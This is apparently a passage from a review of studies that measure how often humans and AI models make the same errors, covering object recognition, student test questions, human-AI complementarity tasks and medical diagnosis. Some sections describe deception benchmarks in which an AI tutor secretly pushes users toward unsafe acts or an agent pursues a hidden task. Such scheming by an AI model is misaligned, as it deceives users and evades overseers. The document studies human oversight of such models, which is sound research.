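That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the study has no human–human ceiling. Each person saw different images, so each image has only one human answer and two people can't be compared. In the 2020 conflict images, the average κ between people was only 0.331. A model with a κ of 0.45 might be as consistent with people as they are with one another, or much less consistent.

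Combining images from different distortion levels can also inflate κ. Suppose a person and a model are both right on 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the images at the five levels, and their errors are independent within each level. κ is zero at every level but 0.32 for all the images together, because both do worse on more distorted images. Li and colleagues describe comparing each model with the full list of human responses, which suggests that they combined the levels. The 2021 benchmark calculated κ separately for each condition before averaging, so similar ranges in the two studies do not show that the overlap is the same.

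### Silhouettes and frontier models

Athreya and Malladi's August 2026 study is more favorable to recent models. It tests whether models group visual elements as people do, a question that goes back to the Gestalt psychologists of the early 20th century. In one of its four tasks, 45 models identified objects from 80 of the silhouettes used in 2020, and the researchers compared the models' errors with those of the same ten people.

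*More Accurate, Less Human* covers 45 models, 34 of which were more accurate than the average person, who got 71.9% right. Of those 34 models, 30 had a κ below the human–human average of 0.489. Their median was 78% of that value. The title refers to this result, but it is easy to misread as a claim that models become less humanlike as they become more accurate. Across all 45 models, accuracy and humanlikeness had a positive rank correlation of 0.38, and the least accurate models were among the least humanlike.

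The other four matched or exceeded it:

| Model | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |

Athreya and Malladi report a range of 0.54 to 0.59 for the strongest frontier models, but only the first two models fall within it. With 80 images, even those two models' lead over the average human pair is uncertain.

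Among the 34 models that beat people, accuracy has almost no correlation with κ (about 0.06, calculated from the published table). Newer versions were sometimes more accurate but less humanlike than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 5 got 82.5% right with a κ of 0.319, compared with 76.2% and 0.471 for Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly more accurate than Opus 4.6 but had a much lower κ, at 0.329.

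High accuracy explains some of the shortfall. A model that is right 85% of the time cannot have a κ above 0.62 with a person who is right 72% of the time. But Opus 4.7 could have reached about 0.74 and its κ was less than half that, so this limit doesn't explain its low score.

Scoring the models against the average of ten people instead of individuals hardly affects this comparison. The choice of person matters far more, since individual people's κ against the average of the other nine ranged from 0.313 to 0.616. Random errors lower people's values, while the commercial models ran at the least random setting where that was possible, so a κ near the top of that range doesn't make Claude Opus 4.6 more human than most people.

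How researchers obtain a network's answer can matter more than how they average results across people. In 2020, ResNet-50 recognized 54% of the full set of silhouettes using its ordinary ImageNet categories. Athreya and Malladi instead used half of the silhouettes to derive typical internal representations of the 16 categories, then compared these with the network's representation of each image in the other half. A ResNet-50 tested this way got 74% right and had a κ of 0.315. People's and networks' mistakes may therefore seem to overlap more because the method used other silhouettes to define the categories.

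A high κ on silhouettes does not carry over to other tasks either. In one of them, models saw three objects and chose the one least like the other two. κ does not apply to this task, because the correct answer is by definition the one people usually give. Claude Opus 4.6 gave that answer 40% of the time, barely more than the 39% it would have scored by always choosing the same position. GPT-5.5 did best, at 56%. On silhouettes, CLIP came close to the human ceiling with a κ of 0.453, but SigLIP, another image–text model, reached only 0.365 despite being more accurate, so learning from captions is not enough by itself to produce a high κ.

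On silhouettes, which were already the exception in 2020, the mistakes of a few recent models now overlap with people's about as much as people's mistakes overlap with one another's. This is compatible with the finding by Xu and colleagues that no model approaches the human ceiling, because they tested CLIP and similar models on distorted images but none of the chatbots that did best on silhouettes. It is still unknown whether any recent model matches the overlap between people on blurred, noisy or otherwise distorted pictures.

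### Short displays and artificial images

A common objection to these experiments is that the time limit puts people at a disadvantage. Someone who sees a picture for 200 milliseconds has no time to look around it, and may miss a detail or click the wrong icon. A model can process the whole image and has no deadline. People's errors may therefore reflect the time limit more than how they recognize objects.

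Researchers show the images briefly to limit eye movements and repeated processing in the brain, which makes the task more like a single pass through a network. They use odd, difficult images because measuring κ requires errors, and in the 2020 study people and networks were both about 96% accurate on ordinary photos. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that neuroscientists learned how cells in the visual system work by showing animals artificial bars, and that unnatural images first revealed the networks' reliance on texture. These are good reasons for studying visual strategies this way, but the amount of overlap might differ if people could take their time.

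More time could move κ in either direction. In the earlier example with 800 easy and 200 hard items, the person failed on 10% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, and the model on 5% and 30%. The table shows what would happen if extra time helped the person mainly with one group or the other:

| Person's error rates | Expected κ between two such people | Expected κ between the person and the model |
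|---|---|---|
| 10% of easy items, 60% of hard items | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 2% of easy items, 60% of hard items | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 10% of easy items, 20% of hard items | 0.02 | 0.04 |

If extra time mostly prevents careless slips on easy pictures, the remaining errors are mostly on hard ones and both values rise. If it mostly helps people with the hard pictures, both values fall almost to zero. The gap between people and models could widen or disappear even if the model doesn't change.

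In the LAION-C study, Li and colleagues showed people each image for 2.5 seconds, more than twelve times as long as in 2020, and then gave them two seconds to respond. The best models still did much better than people on the checkerboard, shapes and stickers images, so the time limit in earlier studies is unlikely to be the only reason people and models perform differently. Missing information doesn't fully explain the difference either. After training on pictures with the same distortions, one model recognized 98% of the checkerboard images and 90% of those covered in shapes, so most of them still contained enough information to identify the object. People didn't practice on these distortions because the warm-up deliberately used others.

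The study cannot show how the extra time affected error overlap, because it also used different images from the earlier experiments and has no human–human ceiling. Athreya and Malladi's results can't show this either, because their human answers come from the same 200-millisecond displays. With more time, people might have been as accurate as some of the 34 models that outperformed them. A direct test, which none of these studies ran, would show the same images to comparable groups, either for 200 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and calculate both human–human and human–model κ for each group.

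The time limit is a serious drawback for anyone who wants people to check a model's work. A radiologist can enlarge a scan, look at it again or ask a colleague. People who see an image for a fifth of a second probably miss a larger share of a model's errors than they would on their own with no time limit.

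## What has been found for language models and non-experts

In the image experiments, people chose from a fixed list of categories within seconds. With text, people often have minutes and can look things up. They may also write answers in their own words, and someone then has to judge which answers are correct and whether two wrong ones mean the same thing.

A language model's training text may contain the test questions as well as people's mistakes. A model that has memorized the answer to a question most people get wrong will look like a good partner for them, even though it might fail on a new question of the same kind.

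### Students' most common wrong answers

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, tested whether models and students favor the same wrong options. They collected 3,202 four-option questions from three educational platforms, in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. At least 50 students had answered each question, and on average 60.5% of them answered correctly. The models came from the Qwen and Llama families and had 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

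The first test correlated the probability a model gave to each wrong option with the share of students who chose it. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.28 to 0.37 when the prompt listed all four options and the model chose a letter. It was 0.13 to 0.18 when the model scored the text of each option separately.

The second test covered only the questions a model got wrong. The models chose the students' most common wrong option about 49% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Model size made little difference to this rate, although each model was tested on a different set of questions. The smallest Qwen model got 1,781 questions wrong, and the 3-billion-parameter version got 1,078 wrong.

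Random guessing is a weak baseline, because students don't guess at random either. In an example from the paper, 30% of students choose one wrong option, 20% another and 15% the third. Of the students who get this question wrong, 46% choose the most common wrong option. To judge whether the models' errors are as typical as a student's, we would need this figure for the actual questions.

The second test also doesn't show whether students tend to miss the questions that a model gets wrong. Combining the model's right/wrong scores with the share of students who got each question right would give the average κ between the model and a student, but not the overlap with any particular student.

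### Changing one word

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios with two possible completions. In one, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the correct completion is that the soup gets "warmer." People and models both do well on this. If the soup is on the table instead, the correct completion is "colder," and both often get it wrong.

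Accuracy also depended on whether an item was about a distant place or a nearby object, which should be irrelevant. If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali, and so is a painting that was north of Ali before the turn. People were right on 64% of such items about distant places and 58% of those about nearby objects. Gemma-4-12b, a small open model, was also less accurate on the items about nearby objects.

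This model's results were the most similar to people's. It averaged 61% correct, and people averaged 71%. The scenarios fell into 11 categories with two kinds of question each, and across these 22 groups the correlation between the model's results and people's accuracy was 0.89. For individual items within a group, the match was only moderate. More accurate models, such as DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%), matched people less well.

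Lapses of attention don't fully explain people's errors. In a second group of 70 people, who saw some questions twice, accuracy on the first and second attempts had a correlation of 0.60. But some of the errors may reflect a debatable answer key. The second soup scenario doesn't state that the soup was hot at first, and Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their problems are somewhat ambiguous.

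### Why similar difficulty is not overlap

Even a perfect correlation between category averages is compatible with no shared errors. Suppose a test has four categories of 100 items, and a person and a model each get 10, 20, 30 and 40 items wrong in them. The correlation is 1, but the overlap depends on which items they miss within each category:

| Errors within each category | Shared errors | κ | Share of the model's errors that the person also gets wrong |
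|---|---|---|---|
| Never coincide | 0 | −0.33 | 0% |
| Independent | 30 | 0.07 | 30% |
| Always coincide | 100 | 1 | 100% |

Comparing individual items instead of categories helps, but item difficulties for people and a model can be highly correlated even when their mistakes overlap little. Suppose people fail with a probability of 10% on each of 500 items and 30% on each of another 500, and a model has the same probabilities on every run. Averaged over enough people and runs, the difficulties for people and the model have a correlation of 1. Yet one person and one run of the model have an expected κ of only 0.06. The person correctly answers 75% of the items the model gets wrong, slightly less than the 80% they get right overall.

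A correlation shows whether the same items are harder for both people and the model, but not how much harder they are. The number of shared errors depends on the covariance, which is small here because people get even the harder items wrong only 30% of the time. The correlation of 0.89 for everyday reasoning is therefore good evidence that people and gemma-4-12b find the same kinds of problem hard, but it doesn't show how many of the model's errors a person would avoid.

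### The same 952 items for people and GPT-5-mini

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, paired human and model answers item by item. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long stories, reasoning puzzles and detecting deceptive AI assistants. The human answers came from 420 online workers with experience in evaluating AI, but not in the subjects of the questions. The model was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

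Each item had at least three human answers and 20 from the model, and the most common answer on each side counted. The researchers dropped one source on which the model was 98.3% accurate and used 40% of the remaining items to tune their methods. This left 952 for the results:

| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 390 | 266 |
| Model wrong | 85 | 211 |

The model was wrong on 296 items. People answering without its help got 85 of these right (28.7% of them, and 8.9% of all items) and 211 wrong, a conditional miss rate of 71.3%. Their error rate on all items was 50.1%, so if the errors had been independent, there would have been about 148 shared errors. κ is 0.26.

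A single person would probably do worse than these figures suggest, because majority voting raised human accuracy from 43.5% to 49.9%. The model was wrong on 76 of the test items on which it was least confident. The human majority was right on 25% of those 76, and individual raters were right on 19%.

The results vary widely by task:

| Task | Items | Model's errors | People right on those | Shared errors | Shared errors expected if independent |
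|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (fact-finding) | 180 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 13 | 7 |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 180 | 35 | 16 (46%) | 19 | 14 |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning) | 232 | 89 | 16 (18%) | 73 | 63 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 88 | 28 | 9 (32%) | 19 | 16 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 88 | 71 | 5 (7%) | 66 | 62 |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 60 | 11 | 7 (64%) | 4 | 2 |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 64 | 27 | 14 (52%) | 13 | 16 |
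| Web of Lies (deception) | 60 | 11 | 7 (64%) | 4 | 3 |

The last column adds up to about 182, so just over half of the excess over 148 comes from differences between the tasks. For example, almost everyone fails on Humanity's Last Exam. The rest comes from people and the model failing on the same items within a task. The average κ within tasks, weighted by task size, is about 0.16.

On seven of the eight tasks in Xu and colleagues' study, people and the AI shared more errors than would be expected if their errors were independent, although the paper describes the errors as "systematically non-overlapping across task types." Its claims about which kinds of item people and the model disagree on are better supported. In Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor secretly tries to make a user do something unsafe. People caught attempts to obtain a researcher's email address that the model missed, and the model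 caught suspicious links that people missed.

Two features of the experiment may also have affected the overlap. Participants could use the internet and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so some of their errors may have come from another model. In GPQA Diamond, the correct answer was always the first option. Participants chose the first option 38% of the time, compared with 21% on other multiple-choice tasks, so they probably got some questions right without knowing the answer.

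### What 8.9% allows

When a system chooses between the person's answer and the model's, its accuracy is

model's accuracy + share of items where switching to the person corrects an error − share where switching replaces a correct answer

The first share cannot exceed 8.9%, so even a perfect rule, which switches to people's answers on all 85 items where only people are right and on none of the 266 where only the model is right, would reach 77.8%, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. This limit also falls as models improve. If a model is wrong on only 4% of items, choosing between its answers and people's can add at most four percentage points, however good the people are.

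The best rule in the study used the person's answer only when the person's confidence was above one threshold and the model's was below another. It reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points. The rule used people's answers on nine of the 85 items, for a net gain of four correct answers, so it must have replaced five correct model answers with wrong ones. The researchers estimated that the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small.

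The model's confidence was a poor guide to when to switch from the model to people. It averaged 0.81 on items both got right, 0.77 where only the model was right, 0.65 where only people were right and 0.52 where both were wrong. Handing over the items on which the model is least confident therefore mostly gives people questions they also get wrong. Even a threshold chosen using the test answers would have gained only six items. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

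Some of the 8.9% may not be recoverable, because it includes lucky guesses. The largest potential gain, 21.9 points, is on SHADE-Arena, where the task is to judge whether an AI agent's behavior is suspicious. But people were right on only 42% of its items. They were right on 14 of the 27 items the model got wrong, about as many as coin tosses would get right. The researchers see a great opportunity here, but these numbers don't show that people noticed anything the model missed.

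The reference answers for this task are also questionable. A transcript counted as deceptive only if the agent succeeded in its hidden task, so an agent that tried and failed could count as harmless. This scoring would penalize a model for correctly calling such an agent suspicious and credit a person who noticed nothing.

The 211 shared errors limit only methods that choose between two finished answers, so the paper goes too far in calling them a "hard floor" for any combination of people and AI. The model and the majority of unassisted raters both got 11 of the low-confidence items from Humanity's Last Exam wrong. When other raters saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, their majority got two of the 11 right. This may be luck, but people and models working together can in principle find answers that neither would find alone.

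Those suggestions mostly helped where the model was right. On the low-confidence items, individual accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% where the model's own answer was correct. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose only from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### The follow-up on safety tasks

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 3,957 items from eight sources, including judgments about deceptive AI messages, unsafe plans for household robots, cultural knowledge and bias. The 416 raters again came from an online platform, and the models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The human answer to each item was the most common of three raters' answers.

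| | GPT-5-mini, mixed tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6, safety tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| People's accuracy | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| Only people right | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Only the model right | 27.9% | 15.5% |
| Both wrong | 22.2% | 22.0% |
| κ | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Share of the model's errors that people got right | 29% | 37% |

κ is higher in the second study, yet people got more of the model's errors right, because they were more accurate overall. The results for Gemini were similar to those for Sonnet, with only people right on 13.2% of items.

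Differences in difficulty between tasks explain less of the overlap here than in the first study. On the robot plans, people and Sonnet shared about 60 errors in the test set, compared with 17 expected from their accuracies on that task.

Sonnet and Gemini were each still better paired with people than with each other. The correlation φ between right/wrong scores was 0.41 for people and a model and 0.60 for the two models. If the correct answer were chosen whenever either member of a pair gave it, accuracy on the test items would be 74.9% for the two models and 78.1% to 79.1% for people and one of the models. On seven of the eight tasks, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although people were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall.

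Neither study reports a human–human ceiling, so it is unclear whether 0.41 is low. The shares in the table don't apply to everyday use, because Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which a screening model was less than 70% accurate and rejected some on which models made hardly any errors.

Luck also affects these results. On a task that asks which of two replies a user preferred, people were right on 46% of the test items and Sonnet on 53%. On another that asks whether an AI's message is deceptive, both were right on 47%. These two tasks supply about a third of the test items on which only people were right, but guessing would have corrected even more of Sonnet's errors on them. Researchers could find out how many of these corrections reflect real ability by asking a new group of people the same questions and checking whether they get the same ones right.

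People and models can also complement each other just because one is more cautious. On one set of robot plans, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused two that people accepted. Sonnet correctly accepted 15 safe tasks that people refused, and people correctly accepted one that Sonnet refused. In the extreme case, a person who refuses every task and a model that accepts every task never make a mistake on the same one. Someone who always picked the correct answer of the two would then be right every time, even though neither the person nor the model can tell safe tasks from unsafe ones.

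Rules for choosing between human and AI answers again gained little in practice. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of human answer. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of people or AI alone, whichever was more accurate. They also had a language model assign questions to people or AI based on patterns from the earlier study, such as people's advantage in noticing social manipulation. This did no better on average than using the AI alone, so those patterns may not carry over to other tasks.

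The follow-up also tested two kinds of help. Some raters saw Sonnet's three most likely answers with reasons. Others worked through a series of smaller questions that Gemini had written and mostly answered in advance. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the models' errors:

| Raters' accuracy | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| All items, Sonnet's suggestions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
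| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All items, Gemini's smaller questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With Sonnet's suggestions, the conditional miss rate rose from 63% to 79%. Raters rarely chose the correct suggestion when Sonnet had ranked another one first, even though they couldn't see the ranking. On the deception task, they chose it in only 11% of these cases.

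In the earlier study, suggestions did not reduce the number of errors people corrected, possibly because those raters saw only items on which the model was unsure, where its wrong suggestions may have been less convincing. The size of the drop in the follow-up is also uncertain, because the researchers collected each condition separately and have no record of assigning raters at random. The models that gave help also could not search the web, while the models in the comparison could for the fact-finding and cultural questions. On the fact-finding questions, people's accuracy fell by 26 points when they saw Sonnet's suggestions, which may reflect the quality of those suggestions more than people's willingness to follow a model.

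## What has been found for models and experts

The online workers in the studies above had no particular training in the subjects of the questions. Experts should correctly answer more of the questions that a model gets wrong, but they may also share some of its errors, since models learn from many of the same textbooks and journals. Medicine has useful records on this because many physicians and models have diagnosed the same written cases, and a biopsy or a later diagnosis can sometimes show who was right.

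### 2,133 cases and five language models

The Human Diagnosis Project (Human Dx) is an online platform where physicians practice on case descriptions, or vignettes, that other users submit. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 40,762 physician responses to 2,133 of these vignettes, about 19 per vignette. The respondents were 1,370 senior physicians, 139 physicians in specialist training and 2,160 residents. Each gave either a single diagnosis or a ranked list of diagnoses.

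The researchers gave the same text to five language models and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses. The models were Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B, Mistral Large and GPT-4. Newer models have since replaced all five. Each case's author provided the reference answer, and an editorial board of medical professionals checked it before anyone else saw the case.

To score free-text answers, the researchers had to decide which ones meant the same thing. They standardized spelling, plurals and acronyms, then looked for exact matches in SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary that gives each concept a code and lists its synonyms. This worked for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, they used a language model trained on medical text to find the concept closest in meaning. On diagnoses that the first method had matched, the second chose the same code 99.4%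 of the time. Those diagnoses were easier to match, so the second method may be less accurate on unusual wording.

To combine several lists, the researchers gave each diagnosis one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. Suppose a physician lists pulmonary embolism and then pneumonia, while a model lists heart failure and then pulmonary embolism. Pulmonary embolism gets 1.5 points, heart failure 1 and pneumonia 0.5. They then multiplied the points from each list by a weight, which they estimated on a fifth of the cases. Each model had its own weight, and all physicians shared one. A correct answer raised the weight more if the others in the group had failed.

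Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, yet adding one physician's list improved the results of every model. The fifth model was less accurate than the average physician but still generally improved the physicians' results slightly.

### How often one side was right when the other failed

Zöller and colleagues attribute these gains to physicians and models making different kinds of errors. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, a physician included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. When a physician left it off, the models included it 31% to 51% of the time. Together with the overall miss rates, these percentages imply roughly the following:

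| Who listed the correct diagnosis | Model with the fewest misses | Model with the most misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 41% | 31% |
| Only the physician | 10% | 20% |
| Only the model | 25% | 15% |
| Neither | 24% | 34% |
| Neither, if misses were independent | 17% | 26% |
| κ | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Physicians and models missed the same cases more often than expected by chance. Physicians missed 49% of all cases but 62% to 70% of those a model missed. The κ of 0.29 is between the 0.26 and 0.39 for lay people, although the tasks and models were different. Combining physicians with models still helped, because doing so requires only that each is sometimes right where the other is wrong.

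The 49% figure probably overstates how often physicians had no idea of the correct diagnosis. Models had to name five diagnoses, while a physician could stop at one and might have named the correct one second if asked for more. The physician's first diagnosis was still correct in 20% to 26% of the cases a model missed entirely.

The specific wrong diagnoses that models and physicians gave provide stronger evidence of diversity. Two models gave the same first diagnosis more often than a model and a physician did, and the difference was especially large when both were wrong. SNOMED CT contains more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong answers can be spread across many diagnoses while correct answers accumulate on the same one.

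Some of this scatter may come from the matching, because a broader or narrower name for an illness can have its own code. If models phrase diagnoses more like one another than like physicians, their errors will look more similar than they are.

### Eight cases that all five AI systems missed

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on 150 invented primary-care cases in Polish. Respondents saw only a short opening complaint, then had to question a simulated patient, played by OpenAI's o3 model, before giving a diagnosis. The five AI systems were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Kimi K3 and Doctorina, a medical product built on several OpenAI models.

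Eight physicians diagnosed 30 cases each in a session of about six hours, without reference materials. Sixty cases had one physician response and 90 had two. The AI system Doctorina's first-choice diagnosis was correct 82% of the time, compared with 67% to 79% for the other systems and 57% for the physicians.

All five AI systems were right in 70 cases and wrong in eight. If their errors had been independent, we would expect all five to be right in about 34 cases and wrong in about 0.15. In seven of the eight cases that all five missed, every physician who saw the case also got it wrong. Physicians were wrong 43% of the time across all cases. At that rate, we would expect about three of the eight cases to have no correct physician answer if one physician answered each case, and fewer if two answered some of them.

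Seven out of eight is 88%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to nearly 100%. The result also doesn't show that physicians in general would fail on these cases, because each case had only one or two physicians.

How strictly the reviewers scored the answers matters even more. Each case had one designated diagnosis and a list of acceptable alternatives. Doctorina missed the designated diagnosis in 27 cases but named an acceptable alternative in 23 of them. Two of the other four were technical failures that produced no valid diagnosis. If the alternatives counted as correct, all five systems could have failed together in at most four cases, instead of eight. So some of the shared errors may be disagreements over which plausible diagnosis to put first.

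Six of the nine authors, including a co-founder, also have commercial ties to Doctorina. The physicians who graded the answers could see which system or person had produced them, and Doctorina's development lead identified which two of its four test runs came from the right version of the software. These are good reasons for caution about Doctorina's 25-point lead over the physicians. The effect on the shared errors is less clear. Lenient grading of Doctorina would reduce the number of cases that all five systems missed, while harsh grading of physicians would increase the number of those cases that physicians also missed.

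### Diverse errors and a hard core

The AI systems in this study made fairly different errors when compared in pairs. Doctorina and Kimi K3 were both wrong in 15 cases, Doctorina alone was wrong in 12, and Kimi alone in 17, with a κ of 0.39. Two runs of Doctorina on the same cases had a κ of only 0.52, so some of the difference between the two systems may be random variation. At least one other system was right in 19 of the 27 cases that Doctorina missed.

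Errors can be diverse in most cases and still coincide on a few very hard ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are so hard that every model and every physician has a 90% chance of failing. On the other 950, each has a 20% chance, and all failures are independent within each group. A model and a physician then have a κ of only 0.13, but the physician becomes much less useful on cases that several models have missed:

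| Models that all get the case wrong | Expected number of cases | Share that a physician also gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One | 235 | 33% |
| Two | 79 | 56% |
| Three | 44 | 78% |
| Five | 30 | 89% |

In this example, a single model makes most of its errors on ordinary cases, which a physician will usually get right. Each additional model removes most of the remaining errors on ordinary cases but few on hard ones, so by the fifth model nearly all the errors left are on hard cases.

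When Zöller and colleagues combined five physicians' lists of possible diagnoses, the group missed the correct diagnosis in 22% of cases, compared with 49% for an individual physician. The models included the correct diagnosis in 31% to 51% of the cases an individual missed, but in only 17% to 32% of those the group missed. Combining the lists had removed many of the errors that a model could have corrected.

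The two studies are therefore compatible. Zöller and colleagues mostly asked what happens when one physician or one model fails, while the eight cases in the Polish study are those left after five systems have failed. A clinic with one model could expect its physicians to correct a fair share of the errors. If it added four more models and sent physicians only the cases that all five got wrong, the physicians would probably correct a much smaller share. (In practice, nobody would know which cases these were without the reference answers.)

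Physicians and AI systems can all misdiagnose the same cases for reasons other than medical difficulty. Nkansah and colleagues suggest examining such cases for ambiguous reference answers, incomplete questioning, unusual symptoms and shared reasoning errors. The simulated patient is another possible cause, since it was the same for everyone. If it left out an important symptom or described it vaguely, they could all have reached the wrong diagnosis.

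### Missed cancers on mammograms

Breast screening offers a reference answer that doesn't depend on the image reader's opinion. When a woman develops breast cancer after a normal screening result, a biopsy confirms the cancer, and researchers can go back to the earlier mammogram. If the cancer appears before her next screening appointment, it is called an interval cancer.

A cancer diagnosed after a screening may have been too small to see on the earlier mammogram, or may not have existed yet. Radiologists therefore review the old images, but they know that the woman later had cancer, and may notice faint signs that nobody could reasonably have acted on at the time. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists reviewed the mammograms for 119 interval cancers from a Swiss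 program and found visible signs in 37 of them (31%).

*AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) studied 729 cancers from Australia's screening program, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently. Each woman had an earlier mammogram that both of its readers had reported as normal. On review, about a quarter of the cancers were visible on the earlier images and were counted as missed. The rest either showed signs too slight to act on or were not visible.

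Two AI models, which the researchers had adapted to the Australian images, detected fewer of the missed cancers than of the others:

| Model | Missed cancers it detected | Other cancers it detected |
|---|---|---|
| GMIC | 83% | 90% |
| GLAM | 80% | 87% |

The models also did worse on cancers that radiologists found hard to locate. Two radiologists independently marked each cancer. GMIC detected 95.5% of the cancers where their marks agreed almost perfectly and 90.8% of those where their marks agreed poorly. Both models did better on the smallest group of tumors than on the missed cancers, so small size alone did not explain the lower detection rate for missed cancers.

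Jiang and colleagues conclude that adding AI to two radiologists could catch over 82% of the cancers the radiologists would otherwise miss. This follows only if the model read the earlier mammograms, on which the radiologists had missed the cancer. The later mammograms would be an easier test because the cancer had had time to grow. It is unclear from the description of the datasets whether the model read the earlier or the later mammograms.

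Studies of interval cancers found much more overlap. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* covers 46 cancers from screening with a three-dimensional form of mammography. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers 18 cancers in women who had previously had breast surgery or had a marker clip from a biopsy:

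| AI result on the screening images | 46 interval cancers | 18 interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Raised risk score and cancer marked | 16 | 3 |
| Raised risk score but wrong place marked | 11 | 7 |
| Neither | 19 | 8 |
| Share of cancers the AI did not locate | 65% | 83% |

The contrast with Jiang and colleagues' 17% to 20% is unsurprising, because many interval cancers leave no visible sign on the earlier images. In the first group, the radiologists who reviewed the images classified 19 of the 46 as true negatives, meaning the original reading was correct. If the AI also found nothing on those images, a researcher who uses the later diagnosis as the reference answer will count a shared error that more careful reading would not have prevented.

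The table also shows how much the AI's miss rate depends on what counts as a correct answer. The AI missed 41% of the first group and 44% of the second when a raised risk score was enough, but 65% and 83% when it had to mark the right place. Radiologists can get the location wrong too. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, human readers' detection rate fell from 87.5% to 83.2% when they had to locate the cancer itself instead of just identifying the right breast, while the AI's rate fell from 88.7% to 87.5%. A study of overlap should hold radiologists and AI to the same standard, since otherwise one of them will be credited with cancers it didn't locate.

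In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, AI read the images first and a radiologist read them second. The radiologists missed 45 cancers. The AI had also missed 32 of these (71%) but had flagged the other 13, which the radiologists dismissed. In seven of those 13 cases the radiologist could see the AI's findings, so not all the answers compared were unaided.

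All these figures give the share of radiologists' misses that the AI also missed. The reverse figure, the share of the AI's misses that radiologists also missed, matters for a radiologist checking an AI. Calculating it requires a complete set of cancers, including those radiologists caught. Even that set depends on follow-up. If both the radiologist and the AI miss a cancer and nobody diagnoses it before the study ends, the study counts the woman as healthy and omits the shared error.

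Cancers that an AI misses and a radiologist catches, or the reverse, can show where the two complement each other. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 15 cancers that an AI missed and at least one radiologist flagged, and 11 that the AI flagged and at least one radiologist missed. The median size was 9 mm for the cancers the AI missed and 21 mm for those it flagged. This suggests that radiologists could be useful for small cancers, but the sample is tiny, and one radiologist's miss was enough to put a cancer in the second group even if others had found it.

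### What written cases leave out

Biopsies make mammography results easier to trust, but a mammogram contains everything the reader has to judge, while a physician seeing a patient has to decide what to ask, what to examine and which tests to order. The Human Dx cases came with this information already collected, and the editors had checked that it was enough to support the correct diagnosis. This removes one likely cause of shared errors, because a physician and a model may both fail when a patient's record is missing a crucial test result.

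The simulated consultations in the Polish study were more realistic because respondents had to gather information, but they left out physical examination, looking things up and seeing the patient again a week later. With more time or help, the physicians might not have made some of their errors, including errors that the AI systems shared.

The choice of cases also affects the results. Zöller and colleagues note that the Human Dx editors may have favored interesting and educational cases, leaving out some very rare or difficult ones and many routine ones. They therefore regard the gains they found from combining physicians and models as an upper limit. Adding routine cases that both physicians and models solve wouldn't change the conditional miss rate, but adding very difficult ones would probably raise it. In a hospital, physicians might therefore solve a smaller share of the cases a model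 gets wrong than they did in the vignettes.

Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure how often clinicians and a model make mistakes on the same cases before using the model. They know of no published table that compares unaided clinicians with a fixed model on a hospital's own cases and gives all four outcomes (both right, both wrong, only the clinician right, only the model right).

### When experts disagree about the answer

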